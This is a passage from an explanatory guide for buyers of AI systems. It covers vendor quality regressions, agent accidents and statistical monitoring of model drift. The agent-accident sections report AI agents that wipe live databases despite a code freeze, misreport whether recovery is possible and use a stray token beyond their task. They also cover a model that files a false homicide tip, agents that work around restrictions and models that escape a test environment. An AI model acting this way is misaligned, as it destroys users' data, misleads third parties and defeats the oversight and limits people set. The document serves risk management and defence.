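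Customers who bought Claude through other companies' clouds had far less trouble. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. According to FAUN.dev, the repair reached Bedrock on 18 September, two weeks after Anthropic first deployed it. Buyers of the same model could therefore have had different experiences and repair dates, depending on where they bought it.

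The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates according to their probabilities. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic did not say what share of all requests this fault or the third affected.

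The third fault appeared after engineers tried to repair an earlier one. In December 2024 they found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. For example, probabilities of 0.4120 and 0.4125 round to the same value in the 16-bit format but remain distinct in the 32-bit one. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took the workaround out, unaware that it had been hiding another bug. The software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly, and with certain settings this method returned completely wrong results. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. They eventually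 replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were noisy. Suppose a misdirected request is 30 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, average accuracy falls by 0.24 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with about 80% correct answers, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so the fall would go unnoticed. If 16% were misdirected, accuracy would fall by 4.8 points, which would be much easier to notice if the test ran on the servers customers were using. Anthropic has since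 promised to run quality tests continuously on those servers.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the answers people were complaining about. A hospital or law firm would want this protection, but it means the buyer may have to record a bad answer and the request that produced it, and send both to the vendor.

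On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). It published the full account five days later. The account describes worse answers but does not trace any injury or loss to them, so the date of first harm is unknown.

### The same vendor in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a similar account of problems with Claude Code, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the faults were in the product built around the model, not in the model or the servers. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API, which lets other software send requests to them, noticed no problems.

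On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort", which governs how long the model reasons before answering, because long waits made the program appear frozen. Users said it had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April it added a system prompt line limiting the length of Claude's messages. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It published its explanation on 23 April.

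The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of testing. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it from most of the staff who might have seen it. Anthropic's staff were also using different builds of the program from its customers (InfoQ, 2026). One customer, Stella Laurenzo, produced better evidence than most vendors receive. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her findings, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she reported.

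Users reported the problem in all three cases, but these cases may exaggerate how often vendors rely on users to find faults, because a company has little reason to publish an account of a fault it caught before its customers did. Complaints can also be misleading. When OpenAI's engineers investigated reports that Codex was getting worse, they found no single large fault and attributed the complaints to several smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

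### Fixed versions, notices and staged release

The simplest defence is version pinning, in which the buyer requests a specific dated version of a model and keeps using it after the vendor releases a newer one. Vendors commonly offer this through their APIs and less often in chat products. It protects the buyer when a vendor puts a new model behind an old name. It would not have prevented Anthropic's 2025 faults, because Anthropic's servers gave bad answers while running the right model. Pinning the model in 2026 would also not have stopped Claude Code's system prompt from changing.

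Pinning a version works only until the vendor retires it. Buyers still using it must then move to a newer version or lose the service, and those who have skipped several releases get all the changes at once. While they stay on the old version, they also keep any faults that newer versions have corrected. It makes sense to start testing the replacement well before the retirement date, while the old version is still available for comparison.

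Buyers can require change notices by contract so that they know when to test. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. However, people do not always act on a notice. Anthropic told Claude Code users about the lower effort setting and made it easier to change, but most left it as it was.

Notices of faults are often too vague to act on. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), on 27 October, listed the affected services but not what was wrong with the answers, so a buyer could not have judged from it whether to stop using the model. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) was more specific, reporting that GPT-5.6 Terra gave some customers incomplete or malformed answers for about ten and a half hours in August 2026.

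In a staged release, the vendor gives an update to a small group first and waits before releasing it more widely. Anthropic already did this in 2025, and after the Claude Code faults it promised more gradual releases and longer waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable. This limits how many people a bad update reaches, but only if somebody in the first group notices the problem and the vendor takes the evidence seriously. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update did not reveal the problem, and OpenAI did not take the evidence from its expert testers seriously.

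In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The model was less prone to laziness than its predecessor, but it was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat faults of this sort as reasons to block a launch.

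### The buyer's own regression suite

Because the vendor cannot test every customer's use, a buyer needs a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that it reruns after each change. The best cases come from the buyer's own work and include past failures and rare situations where a mistake would be dangerous. The pharmacy in the earlier example would include dose conversions and examine each conversion that the update broke instead of relying on the total score.

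Since the same question can produce different answers, a single failure may not mean that the system has changed. Suppose a test suite has 200 cases, and the system passes each one 95% of the time. About ten cases will fail on each run even if nothing has changed. If the buyer instead runs every case five times and investigates only those that fail at least three times, the expected number of false alarms falls to about 0.2. This takes five times as many requests, and the rule will miss a new fault that appears in one answer out of ten. For the most dangerous cases, a buyer may prefer to investigate every failure.

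A buyer should rerun the test suite on a schedule as well as after each notice, because vendors don't announce every change. The test requests should go through the same product and cloud service as real ones, and the buyer should record the model name the server returns. Even then, a small suite can miss a rare fault. When 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 were going to the wrong servers, a run of 100 independent requests would have had a 45% chance (0.992^100) of never reaching those servers.

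The suite also covers only what the people who wrote it thought to include. To catch the GPT-4o fault, a buyer would have needed cases in which the user is wrong and a good answer corrects the mistake. Catching the deletion bug in Claude Code would have required a test that started a task, left it for more than an hour and then resumed it.

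## Agents that take damaging actions while trying to do their task

An agent can delete a database or submit a form before anyone has time to step in. The best-documented accidents follow a similar chain:

1. The task meets an obstacle, such as a password that does not work.
2. The agent makes a false assumption about where it is working or what it may do. For example, it takes a live database for a test copy.
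3. It holds wider permissions than the task needs, so the mistaken action succeeds.
4. The action requires no confirmation, and nobody can easily undo it.
5. People find out when they notice the loss.

Vendors can train models to make fewer false assumptions, but they cannot promise that a model will make none. Permissions, confirmations and backups are more dependable because people set them up before the agent starts, and they work regardless of what it assumes.

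### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a company whose agent writes software from instructions in ordinary English and whose servers run that software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application and posting about it on X. About nine days in, he declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. On or about 18 July the agent ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records of roughly 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

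Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent said it had "panicked" when the database returned empty results and had run the command without asking. The code freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, so it could not block the command. The agent was also developing the application on the same database that the live version used. Lemkin learned what had happened after the data was gone.

The agent then told him that he could not restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier state. He tried anyway and it worked, so the lasting damage was much smaller than it first appeared. A customer who believed the agent, however, might have given up on the data.

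Lemkin complained that the agent had ignored a clear order and then misinformed him. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said Replit had begun separating development databases from live ones automatically, and was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without changing anything. He also pointed out that customers could already restore a whole project with one click. Most of these remedies concern the system around the model. Replit could provide them all itself because it supplied both the agent and the database.

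### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms, used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and kept its database with Railway, a cloud host. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened on a Friday afternoon.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway's servers. It needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete disks. The agent sent Railway a single request that deleted the live database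 and the backups Crane could see, which he says took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment company kept billing them.

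When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the disk. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than a confession because the model wrote it afterward in answer to a pointed question, and models can give plausible reasons that played no part in what they did. Lemkin's agent was wrong even about whether he could restore his data. Railway confirms that it received the deletion request, but this does not show why the agent sent it.

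The explanation also quotes one of the agent's standing rules, which forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule did not cover what the agent did, because git is a program for storing successive versions of code and the agent deleted a disk through a cloud host. Most programmers, however, would understand that the rule applied even more strongly to a database.

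Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in the post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the sequence of events but not about the causes.

| Question | Crane, for the customer | Abdelwahab, for the host |
|---|---|---|
| Why could the token delete a disk? | Railway gave every token full powers and did not warn customers | Narrower tokens existed, but the easiest one to create had the widest access |
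| Why did the request go straight through? | Railway asked for no confirmation | The API carried out any authenticated request, as automated scripts expect; the website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion |
| What happened to the backups? | They were on the deleted disk | The deletion made them look unavailable, but Railway recovered the data |

The dispute over tokens is partly about what "narrower" means. Railway lets customers limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Crane also wanted to limit tokens by operation, so that a token for managing domains could do nothing else. A token limited to staging would probably have protected the live database, but one that covered the whole project might not have.

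Both accounts of the backups can be true. Railway keeps copies at another site in case of fires and hardware failures, and it restored all the data, two days after the deletion according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). But Crane could not reach those copies himself, so they did not help the rental firms on Saturday morning. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

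When Railway restored the data, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Crane notes that Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems. He also says a member of Cursor's team admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in a mode meant to stop the agent from acting without approval. He does not establish that the same bug was involved in this incident, and it remains unexplained why the advertised guardrails failed to stop the request.

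Crane says little about the part played by his own company, PocketOS, which kept the token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Someone replying in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, said that other customers should be fine as long as they didn't leave such a key "in a random file". That is too harsh, since Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design led customers towards the most powerful token. Still, each of the three organisations could have prevented the data loss on its own. Who should pay for it is a separate question that depends largely on their contracts.

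The deletion was detected the same afternoon, and Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes. Railway later changed its API so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours.

Press reports disagree about some details. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives 24 April, which fits Crane's remark that Railway had promoted a product for AI agents on 23 April, the day before the deletion. Mallett writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model. He also reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time since the deletion, and by then his customers were working again with incomplete records.

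Railway has its own agent, which Abdelwahab says holds all destructive operations for the user to review. Two customers have reported otherwise on Railway's forum. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo says that the agent deleted the database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. In *Incident Report*, murphycrews describes a service that would not start. The agent wrongly concluded that a storage area was missing, so it created a second one, overwrote the working login details and put the changes live without asking. Both accounts are unverified, but the second closely fits the chain, because the agent met an obstacle and then made a false assumption that it could have checked.

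### A Swedish television season

In October 2026 a similar story spread about *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. The newspaper Aftonbladet, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished season, and that the agent had deleted everything. On 14 October, Örn (2026) reported in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* that the broadcaster TV4 had confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about any AI. The report's headline nevertheless presented the agent's role as fact.

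*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that the cause was human error and no AI was involved. TV4 has an interest in the matter, but its conclusion is the only one from a named party. The confirmed facts are that somebody deleted the edited season, a backup failed, and the raw footage survived. Editors must re-edit the season, which delays the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

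The first version of the story still appeared in some coverage after the correction. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation beneath the headline but then describes the AI deletion as fact. Current evidence does not support listing the case as an AI accident.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, during one of Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. The case is relevant to buyers because Anthropic sells the same model to businesses, and because the company had more control over the instructions and better access to the logs than most buyers would.

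The model's job was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, on a police website, described a killing and had a form for people with information. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Anthropic noted that the page did not describe the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

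Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or "submit anything destructive". It had not told the model to avoid forms. A careful person would probably have seen that a false witness statement could do harm, but the instruction left the model to decide what counted as destructive. The rule about git commands at PocketOS had a similar weakness, because it named one kind of dangerous action and relied on the agent to work out the others.

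The tip did little damage. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the form's name and contact fields were blank, the police system marked the message as spam, and no officer reviewed it. The incident was a near miss because a more convincing message might have sent detectives after a false lead. The police said their safeguards did not make it less serious that an AI system had presented invented information as a witness's knowledge.

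Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company had begun reviewing old test records in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving those that seemed safer until last. It shut the test down the day it found the tip but did not tell the police until 7 October, and for those nine days the false tip remained in the records of a murder case. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then and called the delay unacceptable.

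The test fits only part of the chain. Nothing had blocked the model's task, and Anthropic thinks the model was just producing example content. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the case, groups it with others in which Claude worked around restrictions on data or exploited a flaw to run commands on a server. The company attributes most of these actions to "persistence", a tendency to get around a restriction when the model cannot finish a task as given. Persistence explains the PocketOS case better than the tip, because the model that sent the tip had instructions that allowed it to submit forms.

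In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude had instructions to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Several times it submitted the form because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. Novaknown also reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic says the whole group of cases had minimal real-world impact, but it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

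### Why a count of cases is not a rate

Security companies that sell controls for agents also publish totals of accidents involving agents. Researchers can use these totals to find cases worth checking, but not to estimate how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many tasks agents complete without trouble. For example, 50 deleted databases would be a rate of one in 20,000 if agents carried out a million comparable tasks over the same period, but one in 20 million if they carried out a billion.

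The numerator is unreliable too. Crane had an audience on X, but a firm that loses a database and quietly restores it may tell nobody. If customers publicise one deletion in a hundred, those 50 cases represent 5,000. The count can also be too high. A total drawn from headlines in mid-October 2026 would have wrongly included the Swedish television season. Some lists also mix customers' accidents with laboratory tests. The recent incidents in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) occurred while developers or researchers were testing models. In one, OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

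Controlled tests have a known number of attempts. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives rates of destructive action of 40–48% for Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS used, and 18–25% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers had written the beginning of the model's response in these tests, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary session ends in a deletion. They are better evidence that the later model was less likely to continue a harmful course of action once it had begun.

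### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is to give a person or program only the permissions its current task needs. An agent working in staging would hold a token that works only there. A token for managing domains could not delete a disk. The agent could still make the same false assumption, but the host would refuse the request.

Written instructions cannot replace limits on an agent's permissions, because they make a model less likely to attempt a harmful action but do not prevent the attempt from succeeding. Crane likewise calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing" and asks for controls in the token system and the API.

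An agent with narrow permissions meets more obstacles. If it can read files that contain other tokens, it may respond to a refusal by looking for one, as the agent at PocketOS did when it encountered mismatched login details. The buyer therefore has to limit what the agent can find as well as what it is given, for example by running it on a separate machine or account that holds no other passwords or tokens.

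Railway offers a connection designed for agents, with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens that are never stored in a file. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach. These limits protect the buyer only after somebody has found and cancelled any tokens that allow less safe access. The agent at PocketOS bypassed Railway's safer routes by using an old token to call the API directly, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

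### Backups that the agent cannot reach

A backup should survive whatever destroys the original, but an agent with a token that can delete both could destroy the backup too. It is safer to keep the backup with another provider, or at least in another account whose password the agent can't access. After reading about PocketOS, one Railway customer in sungkhum's thread added another backup beyond the host's standard ones.

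A buyer who can restore the latest backup loses only the data added since it was made. With nightly backups, a deletion at 5 p.m. destroys less than a day's work. The backup Crane restored lacked three months of his customers' bookings, which were missing until Railway recovered them. Buyers also need to practise restoring their data, since a backup can fail without anyone noticing. TV4's did, and the cause there was apparently an ordinary human mistake, so this precaution is useful with or without an agent.

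### Confirmation before irreversible steps

A confirmation works only if the agent cannot supply it. Crane suggests making the user type the name of the disk, or approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would slow a person down but not an agent, which can type it too. A message to somebody's phone is better if the agent cannot read the phone's messages.

If an agent asks permission for every small step, people will start approving requests without reading them, much as hospital staff stop responding to frequent false alarms. Confirmations are best kept for steps that nobody can reverse, such as deleting data, paying money or sending something outside the organisation. Railway lets customers collect routine changes into one list and review them before any take effect.

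A delay can provide some of the same protection. Under Railway's new rule, a deleted disk can be recovered for 48 hours, which would have been ample time for Crane. But a delay helps only if somebody notices the problem before it ends, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip. Monitoring an agent's log as it works could shorten the time to detection. The sender cannot recall a form once it has reached someone else's system, so the agent's software would have to hold the form until a person approved it.

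Combining several safeguards can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose agents at a large company perform 50,000 tasks a month and attempt one mistaken deletion in every 10,000 tasks, or five a month. If narrow permissions block 80% of these attempts, one succeeds each month. If staff notice and reverse 95% of successful deletions within 48 hours, the company permanently loses data about once every 20 months. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. They did not at PocketOS, where the same token gave access to the live database and to the one route on which deletions took effect immediately.

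### Test copies of live systems

A test copy of a system lets an agent make mistakes on data that nobody needs. PocketOS's agent was working in a test copy, but the token it found also worked on the live system. Replit's agent was working directly on the live database of the application it was building. A useful copy has its own disks, passwords and tokens. The buyer can check that it is separate by deleting the copy's database and confirming that the live system still works.

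Tests that involve other people's websites need the same treatment. Anthropic could have given Claude Haiku 4.5 an imitation of the police page whose form sent its contents to the testers. The model might have written the same false statement, and the testers could have read it that night.

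## How buyers can detect falling performance with statistics

When a model that scores patients or loan applicants becomes less accurate, the problem is harder to notice than a deleted database, which people discover within hours. The new mistakes look like the old ones, so someone has to count them to find the increase. Counting works for systems that produce a score, a class or a prediction, because buyers can usually check the output against the eventual outcome. Free text seldom has one right answer, so it needs other methods.

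Banks do this kind of counting routinely. They use credit scorecards, which are models that estimate a customer's chance of defaulting (usually defined as missing three payments within 12 months). Many of the standard techniques, and much of the criticism of them, come from banking.

### From baseline to investigation

A buyer's monitoring follows the same steps whatever the product:

1. Record a baseline of the inputs, scores and errors while the system is working acceptably.
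2. Choose a measure, such as the error rate or the mix of inputs.
3. Compare live data with the baseline at regular intervals.
4. Raise an alarm if the measure crosses a limit.
5. Investigate the cause and decide what to do.

The baseline should come from the buyer's own setting, since a vendor's figures may not apply there, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis model. A hospital can get one by running a new model for a few months and storing its scores without showing them to staff. Many buyers seem to skip this. At the NIST workshops, Rao and colleagues heard attendees ask whether anyone had established baselines, and call for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Buyers would do best to set the threshold before any results come in, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose one that the results don't cross.

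An alarm shows that something has changed but not what. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scorecard that treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks the credit records of the whole population for a marketing campaign. This adds an enquiry to everyone's record and moves many people into the high-risk group, although their finances have not changed. A bank that took the alarm to mean that risk had risen might start refusing customers who could repay, when it needs to correct the input instead.

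Someone also needs the authority to act on the investigation's findings. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, has urged buyers of AI medical devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).

### The population stability index

The most common measure of change in inputs or scores is the population stability index. The analyst divides cases into bins, such as low, medium and high risk. The index is the sum over all bins of (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*), where *q* is a bin's share of the baseline, *p* is its share of the live data, and ln is the natural logarithm.

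Suppose that when a lender recorded its baseline, 50% of its applicants were low risk, 30% medium and 20% high. This month the shares are 35%, 35% and 30%.

| Risk band | Baseline *q* | Live *p* | *p* − *q* | ln(*p*/*q*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.0077 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.0405 |
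| **Index** | | | | | **0.10** |

*p* − *q* and the logarithm always have the same sign, so their product is never negative and a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. If a bin is empty in one of the two samples, the index becomes infinite, so analysts have to merge small bins.

By custom, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The lender's result is on the border between the first two. These limits are not based on any calculation of risk. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that banks use them without considering how often they produce a false alarm or miss a real shift.

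Both error rates depend on the number of cases. Even if the population has not changed, a small sample will differ from the baseline by chance. To measure this effect, an analyst can draw many random samples from the baseline, each with as many cases as the live data, and calculate the index for each. The analyst then finds the value that only 5% of them exceed. With three bins and a large baseline, that value is about 6 divided by the number of live cases. It is 0.10 for 60 applicants, so the lender's result could be due to chance. For 600 applicants it is 0.01, and an index of 0.10 would be almost impossible without a real change.

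More bins make chance differences larger. With ten equal bins and 100 live cases, the index will exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even when nothing has changed. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) concludes that fixed limits lead banks to rebuild models too often with small samples and not often enough with large ones. It proposes limits that vary with sample size and number of bins.

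An ordinary significance test has the opposite problem. In a large sample, it will detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard built on 100,000 customers, half of them men. In a later sample of the same size, 50.5% are men. A standard test gives a probability of only 0.15% that chance alone would produce so large a difference, so the analyst would have to declare the population unstable. The stability index for the same change is 0.0001, which indicates almost no change. A bank that rescores millions of customers a month would get such alarms constantly if it relied on the significance test.

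du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measures that are easier to explain to managers. One is the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller share in each bin. For the lender it is 35 + 30 + 20, or 85%. Another is the largest relative change in any bin, which here is 50%, because the high-risk band has grown from 20% to 30% of applicants. The buyer chooses how much change to tolerate according to how much it would lose if the model were wrong. That choice is also a judgement, but the buyer has at least made it for its own product.

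### Why changed inputs and lost accuracy are different things

The index compares inputs or scores, not outcomes. Suppose the lender's scorecard predicts default rates of 2% for low-risk customers, 5% for medium-risk customers and 10% for high-risk customers, and that these predictions were right when the lender recorded its baseline.

| Situation | Index | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
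| Baseline | 0 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| More high-risk applicants, who behave as before | 0.10 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Same mix of applicants, but each band defaults twice as often | 0 | 4.5% | 9.0% |

When more high-risk people apply, the index rises, but the scorecard remains correct because it predicted the additional defaults. If interest rates go up and every group defaults twice as often, the scorecard is badly wrong, but the index stays at zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that scorecards for customers already behind on their payments can look stable while inflation or interest rates reduce those customers' ability to pay.

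Two changes in the inputs can also offset each other in the average score. If applicants' incomes fall while their average age rises, one change may raise the predicted risk and the other lower it, leaving the average score the same. An analyst who watches only the average would miss both changes. It is safer to calculate the index for each input as well as for the final score.

Despite these faults, the index is useful because the lender can calculate it on the day the applications arrive, a year before it knows who has defaulted. An alarm is a reason to look more closely, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model is still accurate.

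### Adding up small excesses

Once outcomes are available, the buyer can monitor errors directly. Suppose staff check 200 outputs a week and the normal error rate is 5%, or ten errors a week. If the rate rises to 8%, they will find an average of 16. But the count varies by chance, and even at the normal rate they will find 16 or more errors in about two weeks a year. An alarm based on a single week's count will therefore either go off too often or go off only after a very bad week.

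The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from successive weeks. Each week *t*, the analyst subtracts a reference value *k* from the number of errors *x*ₜ and adds the result to a running total *S*. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero, so that a long run of good weeks cannot hide a later decline. In symbols, *S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*). The alarm goes off when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. A common choice for *k* is halfway between the normal level and the level the buyer wants to detect, which here is 13.

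| Week | Errors | Errors − 13 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 14 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 18 | 5 | 12 |

The alarm goes off in week 4 with a threshold of 5 and in week 6 with a threshold of 10. A conventional limit for single weeks, three standard deviations above the average, would be about 19 errors, and none of these weeks reaches it.

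A low threshold detects a decline sooner but produces more false alarms. In this example, a threshold of 5 takes about two weeks on average to detect a jump in the error rate to 8%, and gives a false alarm about once a year. A threshold of 10 takes about four weeks to detect the same jump, and gives a false alarm about once every 16 years.

The lower threshold seems better for a single model. But a hospital group with 50 such models would then have nearly one false alarm a week, and its analysts might start ignoring the alarms, as nurses do with sepsis alerts. The higher threshold would produce about three false alarms a year across the group. The group could also use the lower threshold only for the models whose mistakes are most dangerous.

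These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice errors often cluster, for instance when a faulty scanner spoils a whole day's images, and clusters cause extra false alarms. A small rise in the error rate may also go undetected for years. At 6%, the average is 12 errors a week, below the reference value *k*, so the total tends to drift back to zero. A buyer who wants to detect a change this small needs a lower *k*, and has to accept more false alarms or a longer wait.

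### The cost of waiting for outcomes

A label is the record of whether an output was right, and label delay is the wait for that record. Rao and colleagues quote research that describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Buyers have to wait for each outcome, and then until they have collected enough outcomes to tell whether performance has fallen.

The number required depends on the size of the change. Suppose a buyer wants to distinguish an error rate of 8% from the normal 5%. It uses a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (statisticians call this 80% power). For a normal rate *p*₀ and a raised rate *p*₁, the usual formula for the number of cases is

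*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

With 0.05 and 0.08, this gives about 480 labelled cases. If staff can label 20 a week, collecting them takes 24 weeks.

Buyers can detect a large decline much faster. The same formula gives about 26 cases for a rise from 5% to 20%, though it is only a rough guide at such small numbers. A rise from 5% to 6% requires nearly 4,000 cases, which would take almost four years at 20 a week. Most buyers could not detect such a small decline in practice, even though it may affect many people.

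The wait for each outcome adds to this. A sepsis model's predictions turn out right or wrong within days, but du Pisanie and colleagues note that a bank must wait until the end of the outcome period, 12 months in their example, to compare predicted defaults with actual ones. If the scorecard went wrong today, the first relevant labels would arrive in a year, and the bank would need another 24 weeks to collect 480 of them, making the detection lag about 76 weeks. At 1,000 decisions a week, three extra errors per hundred would add up to about 2,300 extra wrong decisions in that time.

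The vendor may also have replaced the model by then, in which case the labels apply to a version that is no longer running. A buyer therefore needs to store the model version, the inputs and the score with each case, so that staff can later match the outcome to the version that produced the score.

More labelling shortens the second part of the delay. At 100 labels a week, it takes about five weeks instead of 24. An early substitute for the final outcome can shorten the first part. For example, a lender could count customers who miss their first payment, which would give it some evidence within a month or two. But some people miss one payment and then recover, and the relation between a first missed payment and a default may change, so the lender needs to check the substitute against real defaults as they come in.

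The labelled cases should be a random sample. If staff label only the cases that people complain about, the error rate will look far too high, and it will rise and fall with people's willingness to complain. Missed cases will be rare in the sample, because a patient whom the model wrongly passed over may not know that a model was involved.

### Checking subgroups

An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients belong to one group, and that the model's error rate rises from 5% to 20% for them but stays at 5% for everyone else. The overall error rate rises only to 6.5%. To detect that rise, the hospital would need about 1,800 labelled cases, which would take 90 weeks if it labelled 20 a week. If it tracked the group separately, it would need about 26 labelled cases from that group, which random sampling at the same rate would provide in about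 13 weeks.

Averages can also mislead a buyer who is choosing between products. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the model with the best average performance could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*).

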